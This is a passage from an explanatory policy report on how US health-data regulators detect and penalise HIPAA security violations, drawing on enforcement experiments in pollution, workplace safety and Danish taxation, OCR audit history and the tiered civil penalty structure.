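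The biggest difference from health data is in how violations are detected. Under the Clean Water Act, mills measure their own discharges and report them to the regulator, so a manager who hears about a fine has good reason to think her own violation would be detected. A hospital manager usually has no such reason, so news of a fine may change his conduct less.

Firms also respond to different kinds of enforcement. *When and why do plants comply?* (2005) examined air pollution at 116 pulp and paper mills between 1979 and 1990. Enforcement raised compliance overall, but plants that belonged to larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. Large hospital chains may be similar, in which case inspections without penalties would improve compliance most at small providers. Plants with water pollution or workplace safety violations were also less likely to comply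 with the air rules. A regulator that knows little about a firm could therefore ask other regulators about its record.

### Escalating fines compared with flat fines

A regulator could also deter violations by fining everyone more from the start, so a test of whether escalation is worth having must compare it with flat fines that are equally demanding by some measure. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) makes this comparison for US air pollution, where the Environmental Protection Agency imposes high fines on repeat offenders and can label a plant a "high priority violator".

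To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose equipment fails without warning at 100 plants, causing a violation at each. Each repair costs $100,000. Plants that make the repair will comply next year, and the rest will violate again.

Under escalating fines, the regulator charges $10,000 for the first violation and $110,000 for the second. Every plant pays $10,000 and then makes the repair, because the repair is cheaper than the second fine. The regulator collects $1 million for 100 violations in total and never has to impose the larger fine.

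Now make the fine flat. There are two ways to do it:

- *Collect the same amount in fines.* The regulator charges $5,000 per violation. No plant makes a repair at that price, so all 100 violate in both years. The regulator again collects $1 million, but violations double to 200.
- *Allow the same amount of pollution.* The regulator charges $110,000 per violation, starting with the first. Every plant pays and then makes the repair. There are again 100 violations, but the plants pay $11 million, eleven times as much.

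Blundell and colleagues built a model in which a plant decides when to invest in pollution controls, weighing the cost against the fines and scrutiny it expects. From the choices that plants actually made, they estimated how strongly different plants sought to avoid investment, fines and the "high priority" label. Then they simulated a regulator that ignored each plant's record. With total fines held constant, damage from pollution rose by 164 percent. Keeping damage constant instead required raising fines by 519 percent.

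These numbers are large, and they matter because big fines take time to impose and firms contest them. If firms change their conduct mainly because of the threat of a big second fine, the regulator can spend less time in court.

These figures also come from a simulation. Nobody switched escalation off at real plants, so the results depend on the model's assumption that managers look ahead and compare costs. They also depend on how well the regulator can see what plants do. In the simplified version that Blundell and colleagues use to explain the idea, inspections cost nothing and always reveal a violation. An agency that finds violations only by luck can't escalate reliably, because most repeat offenders will look like first offenders.

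Escalation may work for reasons besides money. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that firms also respond to being treated fairly, but Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, pointed out that researchers had rarely tested the theory of responsive regulation as a whole. To make it testable, they separated a tit-for-tat version from a "restorative justice" version, in which the regulator tries to get the offender to accept responsibility and put things right.

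Parker and Nielsen studied how businesses see Australia's competition regulator. They found that firms that saw it as a threat managed compliance somewhat better, and that firms that saw it as both strong and fair had better compliance management and better attitudes. This gives the theory only moderate support. Conduct can shape perceptions, since a company with a good compliance department may have pleasant dealings with the regulator as a result. Good compliance management also isn't the same as obeying the law, and only a minority of firms saw the regulator as responsive.

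One reason may be that firms misread what inspectors intend. For *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, Mascini and Van Wijk (2009) observed and interviewed inspectors and ran a survey. Different inspectors handled comparable cases in different styles, and obstacles often kept them from using the style that suited the case. Firms tended to see inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors meant to be, and a patient first visit can't earn good will if the manager experiences it as a threat.

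### Why extra inspections did little in Gujarat

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test the effect of requiring more inspections. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to a project summary, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, from J-PAL, a research network that runs field trials. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants, bringing it up to the prescribed minimum, and assigned the extra visits at random within that group.

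Plants in the reform's treatment group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards, Duflo and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper. But their compliance rose only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the extra visits going to the wrong plants. When the regulator could choose, it might inspect the plants it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year, while half of all plants got less than one inspection a year. In simulations based on the experiment, the inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though it had poor information about plants' pollution. The researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

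Random inspections in the United States seem to have had more effect than the extra inspections in Gujarat. One possible reason is that US regulators chose workplaces at random from dangerous industries or from lists of those with the worst injury records, so even a random visit was likely to find a problem. In Gujarat, many of the extra visits went to plants that the regulator had good reason to leave alone. Safety inspections may also work differently from pollution inspections. A safety inspector can point out a hazard that a manager had missed, and removing it saves the firm compensation costs, whereas a polluter usually knows about its pollution already and saves money by continuing.

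American evidence also favours targeting. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had inspected the workplaces where a statistical model predicted that a visit would prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. This too is an estimate for a policy that OSHA didn't try, but it agrees with the result from Gujarat.

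Health-data regulators still have reason to use random checks. To target inspections, a regulator needs some idea of who is breaking the rules, and OSHA had years of injury records to go on. A regulator that learns about hospitals mainly from complaints and breach reports may know which ones were unlucky, or honest enough to report a breach, without knowing which ones are careless. With random checks, it can at least estimate how common violations are and find where its other sources are misleading.

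### When only the taxpayer knows the facts

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a Danish tax experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who had filed tax returns. The authorities thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately left the other half unaudited. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

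The audits found far more evasion on income that only the taxpayer reports to the tax authority than on income that a third party reports, such as wages. The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* gives evasion rates of 37 percent for self-reported income and 0.3 percent for income reported by a third party.

In Denmark, third parties reported 95 percent of all income. Danes evaded tax on an estimated 2 percent of their income, and close to nine-tenths of that evasion came from the 5 percent that third parties did not report. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes the low evasion more to third-party information than to any moral reluctance to cheat.

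This is awkward for anyone who believes that most people comply because it is the law. They may well do so, but high compliance isn't evidence of it unless people also had a chance to cheat without discovery. (The comparison isn't perfect. People who choose self-employment may differ from people on a salary, and even a thorough audit misses some evasion, which would make the true gap larger.)

Audits changed behaviour where people were able to cheat. Kleven and colleagues found that people who had been audited later self-reported substantially more income, apparently because they thought detection was more likely. Letters warning of a possible audit also raised self-reported income, and the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit. This is close to a direct test of the deterrence condition, because the letters changed the perceived probability of detection while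 the penalty stayed the same.

Compliance with much of the Security Rule is like self-reported income, because usually only the hospital knows whether it has complied. The Danish results suggest either finding a third party who can report the facts or making audits likely enough that people expect them. Hospitals had little reason to expect an audit in HIPAA's first five years.

### What the hospital studies show

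The tougher HIPAA enforcement that followed the HITECH Act may have made patients' data safer. The studies of hospital security described below don't establish that it did, because none of them isolates the effect of the 2009 changes.

The best-known study, *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014), compares hospitals that invested in security before anything had gone wrong with those that invested after a failure. The sample was 2,386 US hospitals over five years (Johnson, *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*). Kwon and Johnson took a statistical method from medicine that relates patients' characteristics to how soon they fall ill, and applied it to security failures at hospitals. Hospitals that invested early had fewer failures and got more protection for their money.

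The study also found that early security investment did less good when outside pressure prompted it than when the hospital chose it freely. A hospital that buys security software without prompting probably has managers who also train their staff and read the software's warnings. A law can make another hospital buy the same software without giving it the same managers. The study therefore links voluntary spending to better results, but it can't show that HHS would get those results by relying on voluntary compliance, as it prefers to do.

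Compulsory spending can still help if each dollar prevents only half as many breaches as a dollar spent freely, because the hospital might otherwise have spent nothing. Another paper by the same two researchers, based on surveys from 2010 and 2012, offers a hint of this. According to Kroll (2014), a company that helped produce those surveys, complying with mandates such as HIPAA improved protection at the worst hospitals, while organisations that kept and regularly updated a security plan got far more from their investments. This is more encouraging than the 2014 result because an enforcement agency mostly cares about the worst hospitals, but this account comes from a firm with an interest in the subject.

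A hospital can also buy what the law requires and make little use of it. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) call this "symbolic" rather than "substantive" adoption, and argue that it affects how much a hospital benefits from its security spending. A regulator that only counted policies and software licences would rate symbolic and substantive adopters the same.

The 2014 study is of limited use as evidence on the HITECH Act because its data run from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary*, a set of course notes. Almost all of that period fell within the years of voluntary compliance.

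Measuring the Act's effect would be difficult even with later data. The new penalties applied to covered entities nationwide at once, so there is no similar group of unaffected hospitals for comparison. The Act also required hospitals to report breaches to HHS, so reported breaches would have jumped even if security had improved, much as recorded injuries can rise after a safety inspection. In addition, it paid hospitals to adopt electronic records, which increased the amount of data thieves could steal.

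Breaches are also too rare for a study to detect modest improvements. Suppose that 3 percent of hospitals have a serious breach each year, and that tougher enforcement cuts this by 9 percent, the size of the effect in the OSHA study, to 2.73 percent. A one-year trial would need about 60,000 hospitals in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, and the United States has only around 6,000 hospitals in total.

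Measuring the conduct that the rules require would be more practical. Many more hospitals have weak access controls than have a serious breach in any one year, so researchers could learn much more from each hospital they visit. If HHS had inspected a random sample of a few hundred hospitals in 2008 and another in 2012, it could tell whether hospitals had become more careful, though not how much of the change was due to enforcement. The Inspector General's hospital audits could have started such a series, but the report summarising them covered only seven hospitals.

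## Finding violations: complaints, breach reports and audits

Suppose again that a hospital lets all its staff open any patient's electronic file. OCR might find out through a complaint, a breach report from the hospital, or an audit. In 2024 it relied almost entirely on complaints and breach reports. The figures below come from an HHS Office for Civil Rights document and its companion, the *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*.

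| | Complaints | Breach reports | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | Someone who noticed a problem | The firm, after an incident | OCR |
| Volume in 2024 | 30,256 new complaints | 663 large breaches, 74,299 small ones | None |
| Investigations in 2024 | 1,370 completed | 665 opened, 785 completed | None |
| What it tends to miss | Faults that patients can't see | Faults that haven't yet caused a breach, and breaches that nobody noticed | Anything the auditors don't check |

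### What complaints reveal

OCR resolved 28,228 complaints in 2024, including some left over from 2023. It closed 17,466 of these at intake and answered another 9,392 with technical assistance instead of an investigation. That left 1,370, about one in twenty. OCR required corrective action in 663 of those and found too little evidence of a violation in 704.

When OCR responds to a complaint with technical assistance, it saves a lot of work but often doesn't learn whether the complaint was true. A hospital that did nothing wrong may get the same advice as one that has broken the rule for years.

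Complaints work best for violations that the victim is bound to notice. In one of the 2024 cases, a man asked a New Jersey care home for his mother's records in April 2020. The home refused to release them until he proved his authority to act for her, and he sent the proof the next day. He complained to OCR in May, sooner than any audit would have found the problem, and got the records in December. Patients' access to their records was the second most common issue in OCR's count for the year, with 541 complaints. Improper use or disclosure of information accounted for 660, and the administrative safeguards of the Security Rule for 147.

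Some complaints do expose poor security. In May 2017 OCR received one about a ransomware attack on Cascade Eye and Skin Centers, a provider in Washington State, which had compromised the records of 291,000 people. OCR found that Cascade had not properly analysed the risks to its data or adequately monitored its systems. Before the attack, an employee could have complained about the lack of a proper risk analysis, but only if she had known that the law required one and had been willing to report her employer.

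Cascade settled in June 2024, seven years after the complaint. A dollar due in seven years is worth about 21 cents today at the discount rate Scholz assumed for an average industrial company. Slow cases therefore weaken deterrence even when OCR finds the violation.

OCR blames its budget. *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2024) includes an August 2024 letter from OCR's director, Melanie Fontes Rainer, who wrote that complaints had risen from 11,426 in fiscal year 2010 to 46,401 in 2023. (These include civil rights complaints, which OCR also handles.) Over the same period, the number of investigators fell from 130 to 91, which works out to about 510 complaints per investigator in 2023.

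### The duty to report a breach

The HITECH Act gave OCR a source of information that doesn't depend on patients. A covered entity that discovers a breach of unsecured health information must tell the people affected without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the entity must tell HHS at the same time. If it affects more than 500 residents of one state, the entity must also tell prominent local media. Entities can report smaller breaches to HHS once a year, within 60 days of the year's end. A contractor that suffers a breach must notify the covered entity it works for, which remains responsible for the other notices.

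The rule presumes that any improper access or disclosure is a breach unless the firm shows a low probability that the information was compromised. To show this, the firm considers how sensitive the information was, who received it, whether that person viewed it, and how far the firm has reduced the risk. Some honest mistakes are also exempt, such as when an employee opens the wrong file in good faith and does nothing further with it. The firm makes these judgments itself, at least at first, and it has an interest in deciding that no breach occurred.

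Information that a firm has encrypted or destroyed by an approved method doesn't count as unsecured, so its loss requires no notice. If the hospital manager's laptop in the earlier example had been properly encrypted, the hospital would not have had to send 10,000 letters. This gives firms a reason to encrypt that doesn't depend on OCR catching those that don't.

OCR opens a compliance review for every reported breach affecting 500 or more people. In 2024 it opened 730 reviews, of which 663 followed large breaches, two followed smaller ones, and 65 came from news stories, repeated complaints and other sources. It completed 797 reviews that year, including many opened in earlier years, and only 12 of those had started with anything other than a breach report. A table in the source of these figures instead gives 797 as the number opened. OCR's claim that reviews rose by 7 percent between 2020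 and 2024 depends on that figure. If the correct number is 730, they fell by about 2 percent.

Firms took corrective action in 84 percent of these reviews, compared with 48 percent of complaint investigations. Firms with breaches may well be worse at security than other firms, but these figures don't establish that, because OCR looked closely at almost no other firms. If it had examined an equal number of hospitals that had reported no breach, it might have required changes at most of those too.

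Firms also file breach reports only after a breach, so OCR learns of a weakness from them only once it has caused harm. OCR often found that a firm had introduced multi-factor authentication, or another adequate check on who was logging in, only after an attacker had got in with an employee's password, although the firm had been vulnerable to such an attack all along.

Small breaches get very little attention. Firms reported 74,299 of them for 2024, affecting about 340,000 people, and OCR opened two investigations. Most of the breaches involved paper records or messages sent to the wrong person, and investigating every misdirected fax would be unreasonable. But many involved employees looking up the records of co-workers, relatives and friends. A hospital that lets all its staff open every file is likely to have incidents like these, and several in one year would be a good reason to check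 its access controls. OCR could use the small-breach reports to choose which firms to audit, without investigating each report.

### Why breach counts don't measure compliance

The number of reported large breaches rose by 87 percent between 2016 and 2022. OCR's letter gives a much larger increase, from two in fiscal year 2010 to 721 in 2023, or 35,950 percent. The starting figure is hard to believe as a count of actual breaches. The HIPAA Journal's *OCR’s Third Phase of HIPAA Compliance Audits Underway* puts the number at about 200 a year in 2010 and 2011, which would make the increase between three- and fourfold.

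Even a reliable increase wouldn't show that compliance had got worse, because breaches also depend on how often and how effectively criminals attack. Suppose 400 of 1,000 hospitals are careless. In the first year, attackers get into 5 percent of the careless hospitals and 1 percent of the careful ones, causing 26 breaches. Then 100 careless hospitals become careful, but attacks become twice as effective. Attackers now get into 10 percent of the 300 careless hospitals and 2 percent of the 700 careful ones, causing 44 breaches. Reported breaches have risen by 69 percent even though a quarter of the careless hospitals improved.

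Something like this may have happened in health care. Hacking accounted for 81 percent of the large breaches in 2024. Tim Noonan, OCR's deputy director for health information privacy, said that hacking incidents had risen by 30 percent and ransomware attacks on the sector by 45 percent between 2020 and 2024, according to The HIPAA Journal. But counts of successful attacks don't show whether criminals became more skilled or defences got worse, so these figures don't prove that compliance held steady either.

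Better compliance can also raise the number of reported breaches, because the duty to report begins when a firm discovers a breach. The Security Rule requires firms to review their records of system activity regularly. A hospital that never does so may report nothing for years. Once it starts, it may find intruders, or employees looking at patient files without permission, and report more breaches because its security has improved.

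The number of people affected is even less informative. It reached about 243 million in 2024, but a single ransomware attack on a claims clearinghouse accounted for 192 million of them. The number of large breaches fell that year, from 732 to 663.

Repeatedly inspecting comparable samples of firms would be a better measure. Congress gave OCR a way to do this in 2009, when it ordered periodic audits.

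### Two rounds of audits

The audit duty took effect in February 2010. In a pilot in 2011 and 2012, OCR and its contractors audited 115 covered entities: 61 providers, 47 health plans and 7 clearinghouses. In 2013 the Inspector General reported that OCR had not assessed the risks, set priorities or put controls in place for the periodic audits the Act required.

OCR ran the second round of audits in 2016 and 2017. It planned more than 200 desk audits, in which firms submit documents for review, and a smaller number of comprehensive on-site audits. It completed 207 desk audits (166 of covered entities and 41 of contractors) but no on-site audits.

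OCR had published an audit protocol with 180 elements, each corresponding to one or more requirements of the HIPAA rules. The desk audits covered eight of them at most, and no single audit covered all eight:

- *Security Rule:* whether the firm had analysed the risks to its electronic records, and whether it was managing them.
- *Privacy Rule:* what its privacy notice said, how patients received the notice, and whether they could get their records.
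- *Breach notification:* whether notices went out on time, what they said, and whether contractors told the covered entities they worked for.

OCR made this choice because firms in the pilot had struggled with risk analysis and risk management, and OCR kept finding the same problem in its investigations. A firm that has never considered where its data could leak is unlikely to have protected it well. But the auditors checked none of the Security Rule's physical or technical safeguards, so they could have missed that every employee at the hospital in the example could open every file.

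The audits still found many problems. The HHS Office of Inspector General reported that in many cases firms had made negligible efforts to comply or could not show a serious attempt. OCR identified serious compliance issues at more than 70 entities, about a third of those it audited. It then opened three compliance reviews, one about the Security Rule and two about privacy and breach notification.

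The share of all regulated entities with serious problems may have been higher or lower than a third. OCR deliberately audited requirements that firms were known to find difficult, which would raise the audit figure. OCR also describes the participants as willing, and the most careless firms may have been the least willing, which would lower it. Auditing more requirements would presumably have uncovered more problems.

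The lack of follow-up is harder to excuse than the narrow scope. OCR did not require firms to correct the problems it found or confirm that they had done so. It had no written criteria for when a serious finding should lead to a compliance review, although its regulations commit it to conducting one when a preliminary look at the facts suggests a possible violation through willful neglect. Poor paperwork doesn't prove willful neglect, but when a firm can show no serious attempt to comply, OCR should at least ask whether there was willful neglect, and it did so in very few cases.

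The Inspector General nevertheless concluded that OCR had met its legal duty. The HITECH Act requires HHS to "provide for periodic audits" to ensure that firms comply, but doesn't specify how many, how often or how thorough. By 2024, OCR had not started a new round of audits in seven years. A legislator who wants regular audits should set a minimum number and a maximum interval in the statute, and fund them.

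### Must a firm fix what an audit finds?

The Inspector General made four recommendations in 2024. OCR accepted three: to audit physical and technical safeguards (if it got the funding), to set criteria for opening a compliance review after an audit, and to measure whether audits improve security. It rejected the fourth, which was to ensure that firms correct deficiencies in good time.

OCR's main argument was that the HITECH Act lets a firm pay a civil money penalty instead of agreeing to a corrective action plan, and that paying the penalty doesn't oblige the firm to correct anything. OCR can't force a firm to sign a settlement. It had asked Congress for the power to seek injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. With that power, it could, for example, ask a court to order a firm to take patients' records off a public website immediately.

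OCR also said that it couldn't pursue every audited firm with deficiencies, because negotiations and appeals would take staff away from complaints and breaches. It had designed the audits as voluntary technical assistance, and fewer firms would agree to take part if they knew that an audit could end in a penalty.

The HHS Office of Inspector General replied that a firm that pays a penalty still has to comply with the HIPAA rules. Because that duty continues, the Act doesn't need to mention the correction of audit findings. The Inspector General also noted that OCR itself had chosen to make the audits voluntary, and advised OCR to warn future participants that uncorrected problems could lead to compliance reviews and penalties.

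The Inspector General is right that a hospital must correct its violations, and OCR has a point that its power to force correction is limited. A hospital that pays a penalty but keeps its files open to all staff is still breaking the law. Without an injunction, though, OCR can only penalise it again, and a rich hospital might accept that as a cost of doing business. The solution is to make continued violation more expensive than correction, or to let OCR ask a court for an order, but OCR should follow up on its findings either way.

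OCR's argument about participation is weaker still. Firms must cooperate with compliance reviews, and OCR's regulations allow it to open one in any circumstances, even if nobody has complained or reported a breach. So OCR can already require a review of a firm that declines an audit. It would need more staff to do this often, but probably not a new law.

In July 2026, the HHS Office of Inspector General closed its recommendations from *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program*. According to its page for the report, OCR had carried out the three recommendations it accepted, while the one about correcting deficiencies was closed unimplemented.

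OCR measured the effect of its audits partly through a 41-question survey of the firms it had audited in 2016 and 2017. It promised not to use the answers for enforcement, which should have made them more candid. But OCR sent the survey about seven years after the audits and asked firms to judge their own improvement. Re-auditing a few dozen of them would have produced much more convincing evidence.

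### The third round

Sources seem to conflict on whether a third round of audits began in 2024. *OCR's HIPAA Audit Program*, an HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) web page last reviewed on 31 December 2024, announced that OCR had initiated its 2024–2025 audits. They would cover 50 covered entities and contractors, and check compliance with the parts of the Security Rule most relevant to hacking and ransomware. Noonan later told TechTarget that OCR had contacted the 50, and trade press reports citing him date the start to December 2024. But OCR told Congress that it "did not initiate any audits in 2024 due to a lack of financial resources."

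Most likely, OCR launched the round in December by selecting or contacting firms, and didn't begin the audits until 2025. That would explain the conflicting dates, but not the claim that OCR had no money for audits. That claim may be left over from earlier reports, since OCR gave Congress the same reason in its report for 2022. A third round did begin, but it's unclear how many of the 50 audits OCR has finished or what it found. OCR promised to publish an industry report once the audits were complete.

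The programme will probably not grow. The Trump administration proposed cutting HHS's discretionary funding by 12.5 percent for fiscal year 2027, so OCR is unlikely to get the bigger budget it has long sought, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Trump Administration Proposes 12.5% Cut to HHS Budget for FY 2027*.

OCR's current director, Paula Stannard, is expanding an enforcement initiative on risk analysis to check whether firms have acted on the risks they identified, according to Report on Patient Privacy's *OCR Director Stannard* (2026). This is a better test of security than checking only for a risk analysis, but the initiative will mostly reach firms that have already had a complaint or a breach.

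### A proposal to make firms audit themselves

In January 2025 HHS published a proposal to rewrite the Security Rule that would require every regulated entity to audit its own compliance at least once a year. Firms would also have to test their defences by simulated attack every year, scan for vulnerabilities every six months, and use encryption and multi-factor authentication more widely. The current rule treats some of its detailed requirements as "addressable", which leaves firms some flexibility. Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027* notes that the proposal would make all the detailed requirements mandatory.

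OCR chose 50 firms for its third round of audits, while the proposal would cover every regulated firm every year without requiring OCR to hire any auditors. OCR estimated that complying with the whole proposal would cost $9 billion in the first year, according to *HIPAA Security Rule*, a client advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird.

More than 100 hospital systems, provider organisations and trade associations asked HHS in December 2025 to withdraw the proposal, citing the cost and the short deadlines. In March 2026 Stannard said that OCR was still working through 4,700 public comments and had not decided which parts, if any, to adopt. She said the administration might take a different view of the burdens and benefits, but warned firms that there was "a very high cost of doing nothing" (TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates*).

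The government's regulatory agenda once projected a final Security Rule for May 2026. It now lists the proposal as a long-term action, with a projected date of July 2027. HHS published a major HIPAA rule in November 2026, but it changes only the Privacy Rule, according to the National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy*. The National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI* reports that the autumn 2026 agenda still gives July 2027 for the Security Rule. Agenda dates are nonbinding forecasts, and this one has already slipped by more than a year.

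Even if HHS adopts the yearly audit, its value will depend on who does it. A hospital would presumably use its own staff or hire a firm, and either way it would be paying the auditor. There is good experimental evidence on what can happen when auditors are paid by the organizations they audit.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain polluting plants to have yearly environmental audits by private firms. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its auditor, and the auditor reported the plant's pollution to the state regulator. An auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client.

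Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics. They worked with the same regulator as in the inspection experiment described earlier, and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group, the old system continued. In the other, they changed several things at once:

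- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers went back to some plants, chosen at random, and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, as would be expected if auditors wanted plants to pass without looking implausibly clean.

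Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. This improvement didn't come simply from finding more honest people, because auditors who worked under both systems during the experiment reported more honestly at the plants where the client didn't choose or pay them.

The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The effect was modest, but it came from changing the auditors' incentives while the pollution limits stayed the same. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator.

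The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because the same plants got all of them. Random assignment might achieve little without the repeat measurements, since a lazy auditor could still invent numbers. The experiment also involved audits of something that an engineer can measure again a few weeks later. Some health-data requirements can be rechecked in a similar way, such as by having a second auditor try to open a patient's file from a receptionist's account. Others, such as the requirement that a risk analysis be "accurate and thorough", leave more room for honest disagreement, so a regulator would find it harder to prove that an auditor had lied.

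With these limits in mind, a yearly security audit by a firm that the hospital picks and pays looks uncomfortably like the old Gujarat system. A regulator could keep the industry paying for audits without letting hospitals choose or pay their own auditors. It could charge each hospital a fee, pay auditors from the common fund, assign them at random and repeat a sample of their tests. OCR would have to staff the repeat tests, but they would cost much less than doing every audit itself. The same concern applies wherever a company hires its own assessor, including at AI developers.

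### Choosing firms, and making them take part

OCR audits too few firms for audits to be much of a deterrent. If it audited 50 hospitals a year, chosen at random from about 6,000, each would have a less than 1 percent chance of being audited. Under the deterrence condition given earlier, a penalty would have to be about $24 million to deter a hospital that saves $200,000 a year through lax access controls, even if every audit uncovered the problem. OCR's 50 audits cover insurers and contractors as well as providers, so a hospital's real chance of being audited is even lower.

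A sample of 50 also can't show much about the industry. If 35 percent of the audited firms have serious problems, the true share across the industry could easily be anywhere between 22 and 48 percent, so a real improvement of ten points between rounds might go unnoticed. With 400 audits, the margin would shrink to about five points either way.

The results from Gujarat and OSHA support choosing some firms to audit by risk and others at random. Repeated small breaches are one warning sign. Another is a large hospital that reports no breaches year after year, since it is either unusually careful or failing to detect them. The random sample need not be large every year, but it must include firms that have given no cause for suspicion. OCR should report the two sets of results separately, because firms chosen for their risk will look worse than the industry overall.

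Random audits only work if firms can't refuse them. Suppose that half of all hospitals are careless, and that 90 percent of careful hospitals agree to an audit but only 30 percent of careless ones do. Then only a quarter of the audited hospitals are careless, and the regulator's estimate of the share of careless hospitals is half the true figure. The careless hospitals that refuse also miss the advice they need.

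Voluntary audits have the advantage that a manager may speak more frankly to an adviser than to someone who can fine her. A regulator can keep most of that frankness in a compulsory audit by promising not to penalise ordinary problems that the firm fixes by an agreed date. The manager then has a good reason to cooperate and nothing to gain by refusing. The promise shouldn't cover concealment or willful neglect, or firms could safely ignore the rules until an auditor came.

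### What to check, and what should follow

Auditing all 180 elements at every firm would be slow and costly, so OCR has to choose some. But if every audit covers the same eight, firms don't have to worry about the other 172. If OCR instead drew eight at random for each audit, it would check each element about nine times in 200 audits, and a firm couldn't prepare by fixing a few well-known items. Nine checks are too few to measure compliance with any one element, so OCR could include the most important elements in every audit and draw the rest at random.

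How the auditors check also matters. A desk audit can show that a hospital has an access policy, but usually not that anyone follows it. Angst and colleagues argued that hospitals sometimes adopt security measures symbolically. To find the fault in the example, an auditor has to log in as an ordinary employee and try to open a file that employee has no reason to see. This doesn't require a long visit, and for some systems the auditor could do it remotely.

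Finally, a regulator should decide what each kind of finding will lead to before it starts auditing. OCR left this open in 2016, and more than 70 serious cases produced three reviews. A simple schedule for the hospital might be:

| Finding | What follows |
|---|---|
| Its access policy is out of date, but the controls work. | It sends a corrected policy within 30 days. |
| All staff can open any file. | It fixes the controls within 60 days, and an auditor tests them again. |
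| The second test fails, or the hospital refuses it. | OCR opens a compliance review, with penalties available. |
| Managers knew about the problem and hid it from the auditor. | OCR opens a compliance review at once. |

OCR left out the retest, which costs little compared with the original audit. A regulator that can't afford to retest every firm can retest a random sample, as long as firms don't know in advance which ones it will choose.

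## Setting penalties by degree of fault

Suppose OCR has found that the hospital in the earlier example lets all its staff open any patient's file. OCR must then decide whether the hospital should pay a penalty, and how much. The HITECH Act tied the amount to fault, so a hospital that ignores a known problem can owe far more than one that had no way of knowing about it.

### Four degrees of fault

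HHS's *Notification of Enforcement Discretion Regarding HIPAA Civil Money Penalties* (2019) lists the four tiers that Congress created. For the missing access controls, they could work like this:

- *No knowledge.* The hospital didn't know about the violation and wouldn't have known with reasonable diligence. A software update switched off the controls, say, and the hospital's sensible routine checks missed it.
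- *Reasonable cause.* The hospital knew or should have known, but its conduct fell short of willful neglect. Perhaps it ordered new software and the supplier delivered late.
- *Willful neglect, corrected in time.* The hospital deliberately ignored its duty, or was recklessly indifferent to it, but fixed the problem within 30 days.
- *Willful neglect, not corrected in time.* The hospital was just as careless and took longer than 30 days, or never fixed the problem.

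To choose a tier, OCR has to establish what managers knew and when. Useful evidence includes warnings from technicians, rejected budget requests and earlier letters from OCR. A risk analysis that lists the fault is also strong evidence of knowledge. A hospital can't reach the lowest tier by skipping the analysis, because a diligent hospital would have done one and found the fault.

The 30 days start when the firm knew or should have known of the violation, which may be long before OCR contacts it. A hospital that ignores a known fault for six months and repairs it the day after OCR calls is still in the top tier. Prompt repair helps a firm even more if it wasn't guilty of willful neglect, because it still owes nothing if it corrects the violation within the time limit, which Iacurci gives as 30 days, or longer if OCR allows it. The two lower tiers therefore apply mainly to firms that were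 slow to correct violations.

The amounts have risen with inflation since 2009. Most of the current figures below come from HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026). The last column shows the lower caps HHS adopted in 2019, using the inflation-adjusted figures from The HIPAA Journal's *HHS Applies Inflation Increase to Penalties for HIPAA Violations* (2026).

| Tier | Per violation, 2009 | Per violation, now | Yearly cap in the regulations | Yearly cap HHS applies |
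|---|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | $100–$50,000 | $145–$73,011 | $2,190,294 | $36,506 |
| Reasonable cause | $1,000–$50,000 | $1,461–$73,011 | $2,190,294 | $146,053 |
| Willful neglect, corrected | $10,000–$50,000 | $14,602–$73,011 | $2,190,294 | $365,052 |
| Willful neglect, not corrected | $50,000 or more | $73,011–$2,190,294 | $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 |

These amounts took effect on 28 January 2026 and will last longer than usual. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a memo from the White House budget office, Vought (2026) told agencies to skip the next increase because a government shutdown had left them without price data for October 2025.

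### Counting violations

A fine depends as much on the number of violations as on the amount for each. HHS counts violations according to the kind of duty the firm broke. If the firm owed the duty to particular people, each person can count as a separate violation. If a violation continues, each day counts as a separate violation.

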